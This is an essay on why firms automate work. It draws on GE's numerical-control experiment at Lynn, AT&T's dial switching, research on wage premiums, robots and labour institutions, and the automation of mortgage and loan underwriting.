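GE's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, is a better test of motive, because managers there gave operators more say and then took it back. The company at first assumed that anyone could run a numerically controlled lathe, and paid its operators two grades below those on ordinary lathes. The operators argued that they still had to watch for programming errors, worn tools and rough castings. In 1965 they won equal pay after a strike that shut the plant for twenty-eight days.

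The machines kept performing badly. Managers wanted the tape to control them 80 percent of the time, and suspected operators of using the override dials to restrict output. The managers considered locking the dials, but operators also needed them to make good parts. Some of the men told their supervisors, "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers". Scrap and breakdowns rose, and the most modern part of the plant became the bottleneck in engine production.

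In 1968 GE, which had spent more than $5 million on fifty-two of these machines, formed a team to find out what was wrong. The team decided that the main problem was how management had designed the jobs. That autumn the company started its Pilot Program, with twenty-one operators on seven machines over three shifts. They had no foreman, took part in scheduling, inspection and correcting tapes, and received a 10 percent bonus. GE also hoped that the experiment would soften the blow of abolishing piecework elsewhere in the building. But the training it provided in the first year did not cover writing or editing programs.

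Noble's 1979 essay describes what is evidently the same experiment. It reports that morale improved and staff turnover, absence and scrap fell, but that the company ended the experiment after a few years. GE explained that the union wanted to extend it to other areas, and that paying the bonus to so many people would cost too much. A union official who had worked in the programme thought the company was losing control over the workforce.

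GE's reason is more plausible than it may sound, because the union also wanted the arrangement to cover conventional machines. An idle hour cost less on those machines, so the savings from better cooperation might not have covered the bonus. But if GE objected to the bonus, that still isn't an efficiency argument, because a bonus just moves money from the company to its workers, except where it pays for extra effort. GE could also have continued the experiment where it worked. Its decision to reverse a change that had apparently reduced waste suggests that something other than efficiency mattered, either control or pay.

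Figures for output per machine before and after 1968, compared with the cost of the bonus, would help settle the matter. The union asked for baseline figures on scrap and downtime, but GE said they weren't available. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the new responsibilities and how much from higher pay and the attention of senior managers.

### Who programmed the machines later

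The Lynn operators lost their say over the machines, but the machines stayed in place. This raises a problem for Noble's emphasis on the original design, because if the same machine can run with or without an operator's judgment, choosing numerical control did not settle who would make decisions about the work.

His comparison with Norway illustrates this point. By the late 1970s, manufacturers were building small computers into the controls, so that a person at the machine could edit a program. GE did not let operators at Lynn do this and often locked the controls, even though a programming fault on the night shift could stop a machine until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, which made similar products on the same types of machine, operators routinely did all the editing. They changed the order of cuts or rewrote whole sections, and a programmer then approved the corrected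 tape for storage. The local union was powerful and had been studying the new technology for years with experts it had hired.

Noble also asked two shop managers in Connecticut why their operators couldn't write simple programs. They said the work was too technical. When he pointed out that operators already adjusted feeds and speeds and could often read the tapes, the managers admitted that they simply didn't want operators writing programs. This evidence is slight, but it is more direct than anything he has on why buyers rejected record-playback, because the managers were explaining a rule they enforced themselves.

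Even so, few companies managed to do without skill at the machine. Noble found that many had first put unskilled people on numerical control and quickly regretted it, because unreliable programs and expensive collisions required a skilled operator. Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, reviewed successive schools of research on automation and concluded that the latest work, from several countries, pointed towards higher skills. Adler and Borys (1989), in *Automation and Skill*, counted three generations of research on numerical control alone. In 1984, however, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reported that in the firms it visited, running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one.

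Both findings can be true, since companies divided the work in different ways. In *Human Touch*, an article for a machining trade magazine, Eastman (1999) wrote that making good parts consistently still required a machinist who could both program and operate the machine. But he also described large production shops that split the job among programmers, setters and operators, some of them less skilled than traditional machinists. He saw practical advantages in the split, because one person can prepare the next job while another runs the current one. In those shops, separating programming from operating may have been efficient regardless of how managers felt about their workers.

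Control over the program also did not protect workers from losing their jobs. Noble told Shorrock and Selvaggio that he had returned to a Norwegian plant that had excited him in 1977 and found it full of equipment designed to eliminate workers. The employees assured him that they were strong enough to control how many people ran the equipment. About a week later, the plant had a massive layoff.

### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

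AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had far more people to replace than any machine shop. By the 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and more than half its workers were telephone operators, who connected calls by hand, a task known as switching. Mechanical switches had existed since 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on California's Santa Catalina Island. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) used company records, city data and the census to find out what drove the change and why it took so long.

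They attribute the decision mainly to the growing complexity of large exchanges. If an exchange has n subscribers, the number of pairs who might want to talk is n(n − 1)/2. A hundred subscribers make 4,950 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. Operators' work grew more slowly than that, since nobody calls everyone, but faster than the number of customers. Company records show that managers already knew the limits of manual switching in the 1900s. As cities grew, service got worse and AT&T needed ever more operators.

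A mechanical exchange was valuable because it kept the cost of each connection from rising so steeply as the market grew. In an invented example, manual switching costs $10 a year per subscriber in a small town and $25 in a big city, while a machine costs $15 in both. The machine saves $10 per subscriber in the city but costs $5 more in the town. Feigenbaum and Gross found roughly this pattern. Mechanical switching at first paid only in larger markets, and it spread to smaller ones as the equipment improved and the towns grew.

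That explains why the small exchanges waited, but not why AT&T took until 1919 to start. Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", one that many of a firm's other activities depend on. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, billing and customer service around operators, and had to adapt these and the machines to each other before the change would be profitable. GE's managers at Lynn learned something similar at greater expense. They thought they were replacing a man who turned handles, but found that maintenance, inspection and the correction of programs also relied on his attention.

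A wish for control explains much less about the telephone exchanges. An operator had little discretion over the result of a call, because the caller had already chosen whom to reach. If AT&T had mainly wanted to get rid of its operators, it would have had little reason to keep them in small exchanges for decades after the technology was available. That isn't conclusive, because a walkout would have done the most damage in a big city, and a company worried about strikes might also have automated big cities first.

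AT&T's profits don't prove efficiency either, because it was a regulated monopoly that could use spending on new equipment to justify higher rates. Dial telephones also shifted a little of the operator's work to the customer. But these incentives should have made AT&T automate sooner, and they can't explain why it delayed longest where machines were least useful.

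## Robots, wage premiums and strikes since 1980

When GE ended its experiment at Lynn, it complained about the cost of a 10 percent bonus. The bonus was a worker rent if the operators could not have earned that money elsewhere. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that such rents have steered automation across the American economy. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016 machines and software pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere, a loss they call rent dissipation. The paper appeared in the May 2026 issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Dizikes, 2026, *Study*, MIT News).

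### When a profitable machine wastes resources

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms divide production into tasks and assign each one to a group of workers or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Each group has a base wage, but some jobs pay a multiple of it because of a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer who pays extra so that workers will fear losing the job. This premium doesn't include higher pay for scarce skills or dangerous work.

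For one group of workers and one task x, automation is inefficient when

wμₓ/ψₗ > 1/(qψₖ) > wμ/ψₗ

- w is the group's base wage.
- μₓ is the multiple of the base wage that task x pays, and μ is the average multiple across the tasks the group still does.
- ψₗ is how much of the task a worker completes in an hour, and ψₖ is how much a unit of machinery completes.
- q is the number of units of machinery that one unit of the economy's output can produce, so 1/q is the cost of one unit of machinery.

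Automation is profitable for a firm but still wasteful when the machinery to do one unit of a task costs less than the firm pays workers to do it, but more than the same labour earns on average elsewhere.

"You can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told Dizikes. Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour, could earn $20 with another employer, and does work that a machine could do for $24. The machine saves the firm $3 an hour, but the worker loses $7 by taking the other job, so together they are $4 worse off. Employers hire until the last hour of work adds as much value as it costs, so she produces about $20 an hour in her new job. The economy therefore also loses $4, because it has used $24 worth of machinery to free labour worth $20. If the machine cost $18 an hour, the firm would save $9, the worker would still lose $7, and total output would rise by $2.

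Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that an economy loses by getting rid of jobs that pay a wage premium. The premium makes labour expensive, so firms hire too few people for these jobs. If such a job pays $27 an hour, firms stop hiring when another hour of work would add $27 of value. Moving an hour of work there from a $20 job would therefore raise output by $7. A planner would put more people into these jobs, whereas automation pushes them out.

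The argument depends on the premium staying where it is. At $23 an hour the worker would still earn more than elsewhere, and the firm would have no reason to buy the $24 machine, so both should prefer a pay cut. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that a firm and its workers could avoid the waste if they bargained efficiently over jobs and pay together. They treat the premium as fixed partly because it may come from a national contract or a licensing board that a single firm can't change. Their conclusion holds as long as pay doesn't adjust fully. A worker may also refuse the cut because she doubts that the firm would buy the machine.

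Firms in this model will automate even if nobody wants power over workers. A manager who has never thought about unions will buy the $24 machine because she would otherwise pay a wage of $27. The MIT article's headline, which describes firms using automation "to control certain workers' wages", suggests more intent than the model requires.

### American jobs and pay, 1980 to 2016

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. They compared each group's pay in 1980 with its pay around 2016. To estimate how much of a group's work machines had taken over, they looked at which industries employed it, how many of its members did routine jobs there, and how far robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery had cut labour's share of income in those industries. By this measure, groups in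 the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost very few.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that for every 10 percentage points of tasks a group lost to automation, its pay fell relative to other groups by about 16 percent in the lower part of the group, but by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. If automation only reduced demand for the group's labour, pay should fall by a similar percentage throughout the group. The larger fall in the upper part, where most of the wage premiums were, suggests that automation also removed jobs that paid premiums. At the very top, the fall was about as small as at the bottom, which may be because machines couldn't do some of the best-paid jobs. After further controls, the extra losses implied that the lost jobs had paid a premium of 37 percent, or 28 percent after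 an adjustment for working conditions.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also tracked which jobs each group moved out of, using several signs that a job pays a rent. They estimated a premium of 39 percent from pay gaps between industries and occupations for similar workers. These gaps could reflect differences in ability, so they also looked at how much pay the same people lost after their employers let them go, and got 20 percent. They also used quit rates, because people tend to keep a job that overpays them but have no special reason to keep one whose high pay only makes up for danger or discomfort. These estimates were 28 percent based on quits to take another job and 45 percent based on quits into unemployment.

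The central figure of 35 percent is a rough average across a wide range, and the adjustment for working conditions relies on a single survey from 1977. But the methods have different weaknesses and their results all agree in direction, so I find it hard to believe that skill or unpleasant work explains the whole premium.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between the groups they compare to automation. Of this, 42 percentage points come from lower demand for the workers whom machines replaced, and 10 come from lost wage premiums. Dizikes calls the result a share of "income inequality", which is too broad because the estimate covers gaps between the groups' average wages and leaves out income from capital. The loss of premiums narrowed wage gaps within the groups most exposed to automation.

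The productivity estimate is less certain. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines did the work for 30 percent less than the people they replaced. That figure comes from industrial robots in manufacturing, and they apply it to every industry because they have no better one. On this assumption, cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent over the period, but the loss of premiums offset 90 percent of that gain. If the average premium was 20 percent instead of 35, the loss offset 60 percent of the gain. If it was 50 percent, automation made the economy slightly less productive. Total productivity in the United States rose by 30 percent in these years, so by any of these estimates nearly all of the growth came from other sources.

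The earlier example roughly reproduces the 90 percent figure. A machine that is 30 percent cheaper than a $27 worker saves the firm $8.10 an hour, while the worker loses $7, equal to 86 percent of the saving. If the machine were 50 percent cheaper, the firm would save $13.50 and the worker's loss would offset about half of it. At 20 percent, her loss would exceed the saving. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much cheaper the machine is, which nobody has measured for most of the technologies involved.

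A machine that is 30 percent cheaper than the worker costs $18.90. That is less than the $20 she can produce elsewhere, so replacing her raises total output a little. The estimates imply that most of what firms saved was money their workers used to receive, but not that most automation was as wasteful as the $24 machine.

This evidence of motive is also indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no purchase orders, board papers or prices of rejected machines. They infer from the jobs that disappeared that premiums attracted automation, but machines may have become able to do well-paid routine work first. Robots that could weld and paint suited car plants, where unions were strong. Industries with higher rents did automate more, but both explanations predict this. A better test would compare jobs that are equally easy to automate but pay different premiums. The argument about productivity doesn't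 depend on the firm's motive, because a lost premium offsets the firm's saving in either case.

The data end before generative AI, and Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that only routine tasks were automated, so we can't use their results to predict which jobs firms will give to systems that write, analyse and answer questions. There are some signs that the loss of premiums was greatest early in the period, perhaps because firms automated the jobs with the highest premiums first.

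### Labour power and robots across countries

If high pay attracts machines, countries where workers have more bargaining power should use more robots. In 2013 American unions were weak, and American factories had fewer robots per worker than those in most other rich countries. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) explains part of this pattern with the hold-up problem.

In Presidente's model, workers and the firm bargain after the firm has bought its equipment. Workers get a share β of what remains after subtracting the equipment's resale value from the value of output. Suppose output is worth $100, the equipment costs $60, and β is one half. If the firm could resell the equipment for the full $60, the two sides bargain over $40. The workers get $20, and the firm has $20 left after paying for the equipment. If the equipment has no resale value, the firm can't recover the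 $60 even if nobody works, so the two sides bargain over the whole $100. The workers get $50, and the firm's $50 doesn't cover the cost of the equipment, so a firm that expects this outcome won't buy it.

Robots make a firm less vulnerable to workers' bargaining power because they need fewer workers than other equipment does, and the firm can reprogram them or sell them second-hand. Strong labour rights should therefore lead firms to invest more in robots and less in other equipment, especially in industries such as cars and chemicals, where equipment is hard to resell.

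Presidente tested the hold-up explanation on 18 industries in rich OECD countries between 1993 and 2015. He treated equipment as harder to resell in industries that bought less second-hand equipment in the United States. Where resale was unusually hard, moving from the bottom to the top of his scales of labour-friendly institutions was associated with 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots per thousand workers each year, a large difference given the average of about 0.5. Total investment per worker in such industries was about a quarter lower where constitutions protected labour rights. Both results fit the hold-up explanation, and the second is hard to explain if strong unions make firms invest more in everything.

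The link with robots was weaker for some measures of labour power than for others. Only the strength of employee representation was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the share of workers in unions showed no link. When Presidente measured the resale problem by how much each industry invested relative to its output, union membership did matter. In a separate comparison of 53 countries, differences in labour institutions accounted for up to 34 percent of the variation in robot adoption, about as much as population ageing. Presidente warns that these results do not necessarily show cause and effect.

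He also tested the role of strikes directly, much as Aurich and Dittmar did for patents before 1850. He asked whether falling robot prices led to more purchases in the sectors and countries that had seen the most strikes in the early 1990s. Robot prices were available for only a few countries, so he used American semiconductor prices instead. In the OECD countries, a 10 percent fall in price was associated with about 60 more robots a year, or 14 percent of average annual purchases, in sectors where unusually many workers had gone on strike. He found a similar pattern for the number of strikes, but it was not significant under a stricter statistical test. He found no such pattern for days lost per worker. Because the strikes came before the robots, the robots are unlikely to have caused them. But robots may also have been especially useful in the sectors with many strikes, since manufacturing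 had most of the strikes and most of the robots.

*The robots strike back?* (2026), a later study in the journal *Transfer*, instead found no conclusive evidence that strikes by themselves predicted robot adoption in 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017. Strikes were associated with more automation in countries with liberal labour relations, where the law and national agreements leave more to individual employers. In more regulated and cooperative systems, strikes slowed automation.

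Evidence from individual workplaces also casts doubt on conflict as the main reason for adopting robots. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were more likely to use robots. Past strikes did not help explain the difference, though they should have if employers had bought the robots to break up organized labour, as Marglin's and Braverman's arguments would suggest. Employee representatives' influence over dismissals did not help explain it either.

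High wages are also a poor explanation for the link between employee representation and robot use. The link was strongest where employers and unions set wages centrally, which leaves representatives in a single workplace little power over pay. It largely disappeared once Belloc and colleagues accounted for employees' influence over training, working hours and the organization of work. They suggest that representatives help retrain people and redesign jobs, which makes robots more useful and workers less hostile to them. The survey can't confirm this, because well-managed firms may be more likely to have both robots and good relations with their staff.

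### What German works councils change

German works councils, which employees elect at their workplace, can veto dismissals unless a labour court overrules them. They also share decisions about working hours and the monitoring of staff, but have no mandate to bargain over wages. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied what happened to production workers when German plants installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched workers at these plants with similar workers at plants that had no robots, and compared plants that had works councils only with others that did. The sample covered 17,721 workers at 718 plants.

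At plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer if the plant installed robots than their counterparts at plants without robots. At plants without a council, robots did not make workers more likely to stay, and three years later workers were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere, or about 3 points less likely if they were 55 or over. Councils also prevented pay cuts for older workers and for those in routine manual jobs, whose wages were around 3.5 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Findeisen and colleagues found that councils limited the earnings gains of staff outside production, so part of this protection may have come at their expense.

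Despite these protections, plants with councils bought about as many robots as other plants. Their robots were of higher quality, and the plants' productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of workers in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher than at plants without councils, and the gap widened to about 15 points while plants were introducing the robots.

The example of the $27 worker shows why a works council might improve the choice of machine. Suppose that if a machine replaces her, the council makes the firm keep her on at $27 an hour in another job, where she produces only $20 worth. The firm then loses $7 an hour on her. Adding this loss raises the cost of the $24 machine to $31, which is more than her wage, so the firm keeps her in her old job. The $18 machine comes to $25, so the firm still buys it. Because the firm bears the worker's loss, the council blocks only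 the machine that wastes resources. Findeisen and colleagues explain the faster productivity growth in much the same way, though real councils are unlikely to make the firm bear exactly the right cost.

Plants with councils tend to be larger, more productive and better paying. The matching deals with some of these differences, but good managers might still account for part of the result. The protection also disappeared where labour was scarce, since firms that would struggle to replace their workers kept them with or without a council. The study tracked jobs and pay but not workers' say over their work, which they can lose while keeping their jobs, as the operators at Lynn did.

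### Why the results differ

Some of these studies seem to conflict because they measure different things. Presidente counted the robots that firms bought, while Findeisen and colleagues followed the workers after the purchase. Strong labour institutions can encourage a firm to buy robots and also protect the people already working there. Presidente thought it hard to reconcile his argument with an earlier German finding that robots displaced fewer workers in areas with more union members. I don't see a contradiction, because his argument is about how many robots firms buy, not what happens to workers afterwards.

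The effect of worker power on automation also depends on what workers have power over. A machine is more attractive to a firm when workers can raise wages, because replacing each person saves more, and less attractive when they can block dismissals, because the firm may have to keep paying people whose work it has automated. Workers' influence over training can make a robot worth buying for reasons unrelated to wages. Presidente's scale of employee representation combines several kinds of legal right, so it can't separate these effects.

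Strikes probably have different effects because employers have different options. Where an employer can install a machine without anyone's agreement, automation is an obvious way to avoid the next strike. But if workers have a legal right to negotiate over the machine, a strike may delay its installation, and the law may restrict how the employer uses automation during the dispute. Presidente estimated a single average effect of strikes across all these systems, which may be why he found a link that the *Transfer* study found only in liberal ones.

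The United States is one of the more liberal systems, so strikes may well have encouraged automation there. But Acemoglu and Restrepo didn't measure strikes, and a wage premium that comes from a licence or company policy would give an employer a reason to automate even a factory that had never had a strike.

Robot adoption also weakens unions. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli, Colantone and colleagues, 2025) estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018, and found that it fell more in regions with greater exposure to robots. According to IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, this was mostly because jobs moved from manufacturing to services such as shops and hotels, where unions have always been weak, and not because factory workers left their unions. An employer who buys robots only to cut costs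 can therefore weaken a union without meaning to, so a union's decline after automation is poor evidence that anyone planned it.

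## Bank lending: from loan officers to automated decisions

A few bad loans can cost a bank more than the annual salary of the person who approved them, so the quality of lending decisions usually matters more to the bank than the wages it saves by automating them. American mortgage lenders began handing these decisions to software in the 1990s. Economists have since run experiments that compare people with programs on similar loans, which nobody did for the self-acting mule or the numerically controlled lathe.

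### From the underwriter's judgment to a rule

An underwriter judges whether a loan is safe enough to make. Before 1990, American mortgage underwriters applied "knockout rules" that limited the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the monthly payment relative to the borrower's income (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*). An application that met every limit was easy to approve. In marginal cases, the underwriter had to decide whether, say, a large down payment made up for a high monthly payment. The developers of one early program found that underwriters learned to do this from older colleagues over many years and couldn't describe it as a series of steps.

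Lenders could also learn things that weren't in the file, for example that an applicant was likely to lose her job or that an appraiser had inflated the value of a house. Economists call this soft information because an outsider can't easily verify it. Hard information, such as a tax return or a credit score, is easy to document and pass on.

Human judgment was limited because few borrowers default, so a single underwriter saw too few defaults to learn how much each risk mattered. Companies with many loan records could estimate this statistically. They found that credit scores, which summarize a person's history of borrowing and repayment, greatly improved their predictions. The ratio of payments to income added little, probably because people tend to default after losing income rather than because their income was low to begin with.

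Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, did the most to spread the new methods. In July 1995 it asked lenders to add credit scores to their reviews and to examine applicants with poor scores most closely, as American Banker reported in *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. The same year it released Loan Prospector, a program that combined credit history with other facts about the borrower and the loan. For most applications the program returned either "accept" or "caution". A "caution" loan could go ahead only after an underwriter had reviewed it, while underwriters largely stopped reviewing the rest.

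Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system, Loan Prospector, handled 10 million loans in its first six years, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Automated Underwriting Hits Milestone at Freddie Mac*. By 2023, lenders used systems from Freddie Mac or its rival Fannie Mae to underwrite about two-thirds of new American mortgages.

### Speed, prediction and resale

Lenders had an ordinary cost motive for automating. Whenever interest rates fell and homeowners rushed to refinance, lenders had to find more underwriters quickly. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, started building its own system in 1991, mainly so that each employee could handle more loans. Its developers copied the decisions of expert underwriters and did not try to change the lending standards. More recently, *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster et al.) found that technology-based lenders processed mortgage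 applications about 20 percent faster than others, without more defaults.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, separate the effect of faster processing from the effect of new lending rules. Early versions of Fannie Mae's program mostly automated its existing guidelines, whereas Freddie Mac's applied new statistical ones. Lenders seem to have chosen between them based on which company they already sold loans to, so comparing the two groups shows what the new rules added. Lenders that adopted Freddie Mac's program made about 10 percent more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income, and house prices rose faster where those lenders had a bigger share of the market. Automation itself shortened the time from application to closing by only about four days.

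Foote and colleagues cite the case of Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. Many lenders would have refused her because the payments would have taken nearly 45 percent of her income, but an automated system approved the loan in three days. Lending more is an efficiency gain if the model correctly identifies people who will repay. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan point out that higher house prices may have cancelled part of the benefit to borrowers.

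Even lenders that trusted their own underwriters had a reason to use the software, because Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae would buy certain loans from them only if the buyers' own programs had approved the loans. This requirement was partly efficient, since a company that buys loans from many lenders can check a score much more easily than an underwriter's impression. It also gave the two buyers control. Freddie Mac kept its formula secret and could change lending standards at many companies at once by updating one program.

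Fair-lending rules gave lenders another reason to prefer standard scores. Bhide (2017) cites a guide for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many American banks. Under the guide, examiners need not ask for more information about the scoring system if a lender relies on a generic credit score. A lender that builds its own model might predict defaults better by including wealth or education, but these are likely to correlate with race, sex or age, which raises questions about fairness. A bank may therefore choose a less accurate score because it is easier to defend. That would be a mild form of responsibility shifting, although the guide shows only that banks had this incentive, not that they acted on it.

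### Officers who changed the numbers

Banks may also automate because they don't trust their loan officers, many of whom earn more when they lend more. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied an experiment in which a company moved officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers approved 31 percent more loans, the average loan grew by 15 percent, and the default rate rose by 28 percent.

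Taking the decision away from such officers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examined 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they entered the data, and they could change it and request a new rating as often as they liked.

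Officers had good reason to try, because they received a fee for each completed loan and bonuses that could reach 25 percent of salary, while defaults cost them nothing. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week. Its official records kept only the last rating for each application, but most officers didn't know that a little-used risk management system stored every attempt.

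In one case from May 2009, a loan officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, but the rating missed the cut-off again, so the officer changed the figure back to €10,000 and made the loan.

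Some changes must have been honest corrections, so Berg and colleagues examined what happened when the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009. Officers began making many more attempts for applicants whose first score was between 12 and 14, which had previously been a pass. After the change, applicants who first scored 11, and so still passed, averaged 1.93 attempts, while those who first scored 12 averaged 2.76.

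The default rates are even harder to explain if officers were only correcting errors. Before the cut-off changed, 7.1 percent of loans that ended exactly at it after one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 12.2 percent of those that took three or more. After the change, the figures at the new cut-off were 7.8 and 10.1 percent. Further from the cut-off, where officers gained little by changing the numbers, extra attempts made no significant difference to default rates. A loan's first rating also predicted default, but the later improvement in its rating did not. In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that the officers' incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

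The bank had removed its officers' discretion over the decision but not over the information used to make it. It had also caused much of the problem by tightening the cut-off without lowering anyone's sales targets.

Other banks improved their officers' judgment without replacing it. Officers tend to hide bad news about a borrower if it reflects badly on them. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) found that they reported more of it when they knew a colleague would soon take over the account, because the successor would expose the problem anyway. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found that after Chinese banks gave individual officers more authority in 2002 and 2003, the banks' internal risk ratings became better predictors of loan outcomes. Neither study compares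 these reforms with automation, but they show that a bank worried about its officers has other options.

### People and programs on the same kind of loan

The best direct comparison is in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), which uses an experiment at a large American car-loan company. The company randomly sent each application either to an underwriter or to a program that made the whole decision. The experiment began in 2013 and covered about 2 million applications, which led to 140,000 loans. Car dealers offered each loan to several lenders at once, so an underwriter had to bid low enough to win but high enough to cover the risk.

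The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 percent on the money invested. The program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, before counting any saving on underwriters' pay, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a reduction of about 7 percent. The underwriters did about as well as the program on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

Some of the gap arose because underwriters wanted to win auctions. The company restricted loans of more than 125 percent of the car's value for high-risk borrowers. Its underwriters made an unusually large number of loans just below that limit, often to people with a past bankruptcy. Jansen and colleagues found that loans the program approved just below the limit were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than those the underwriters approved.

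Only part of the extra profit is an efficiency gain. Fewer defaults save real resources, since repossessing and reselling cars is expensive. But the program also charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, or about 0.29 points after adjusting for differences in the loans and borrowers. On a $10,000 balance, an extra 0.44 points moves $44 a year from the borrower to the lender.

People did better in an experiment that let them adjust a model's recommendation. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a platform that recommends how much credit suppliers should give their business customers. Half of the 428 suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended amount. Over the next two months, their customers' late payments fell by 13 percent more than in the other group.

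All of that improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. It led to more late payments where many suppliers competed for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider also saw their orders rise much more, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. A model built only to predict late payment would not do that.

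The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment compared more discretion with less rather than people with software.

The two experiments' results on difficult cases seem to conflict because the cases were difficult for different reasons. There are many recorded facts about a car buyer with a bankruptcy, high debts and an old car, and a program can weigh them more consistently than a person can. A small company with no public accounts has little on record, so a supplier who has talked to the owner may know something that isn't in the model's data. People therefore have the most to offer when there are few records, provided they have no strong reason to misuse what they know.

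### When nobody gathers soft information

A lender that stops using soft information may also stop collecting it, and then its model can become less accurate. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) traces this to securitization, in which lenders sell their loans to investors. Suppose ten applicants have the same credit score, but one will default and cost whoever owns the loan $20,000. Interviewing all ten would cost $3,000 and identify him. A lender that keeps its loans should do the interviews. A lender that sells them gets the same price for all ten, because investors see only the score, so it would spend $3,000 on interviews only to end up with one fewer loan to sell. Investors may expect this and pay less for every loan, but since they can't tell which lenders did interviews, no lender has a reason to start.

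Rajan and colleagues studied American subprime mortgages, which went to riskier borrowers, made between 1997 and 2006. In 1997, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained only 3 percent of the variation in interest rates. By 2006, as lenders sold more of their loans, these two factors explained almost 50 percent. A model based on loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults among later loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments and little documentation, for whom an interview would have been most useful.

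Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation for the model's errors. When Rajan and colleagues accounted for them and kept updating the model with newer loans, about half of the error remained. The model had also begun to fail on loans made between 2001 and 2004, when prices were still rising. But Rajan and colleagues didn't observe lenders doing fewer interviews, only results consistent with that. Foote and colleagues attribute the lending boom more to widespread optimism about house prices.

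In the 2015 published version, Rajan and colleagues emphasize that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported measures even if other information suggested trouble. The officers at the European bank did much the same with their rating system. In both cases, a score that had predicted default fairly well became less reliable once people's income depended on meeting it.

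A lender that keeps its loans still gains from interviews, so software alone did not cause the problem in the mortgage market. But lenders kept the savings from dropping interviews, while investors bore much of the cost, so the lenders' own accounts would have shown an efficiency gain.

### Human review in recent lending

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system replaced them completely in 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired new officers and gave them the final say. The AI still assesses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides.

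The company brought people back because it wanted to lend more. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses, and the AI rejected too many applications. The reversal fits an efficiency motive, because the company dropped full automation when automation stopped serving the business. The officers' review affected decisions, since 61 percent of the loans they approved in 2024 were ones the AI had recommended refusing.

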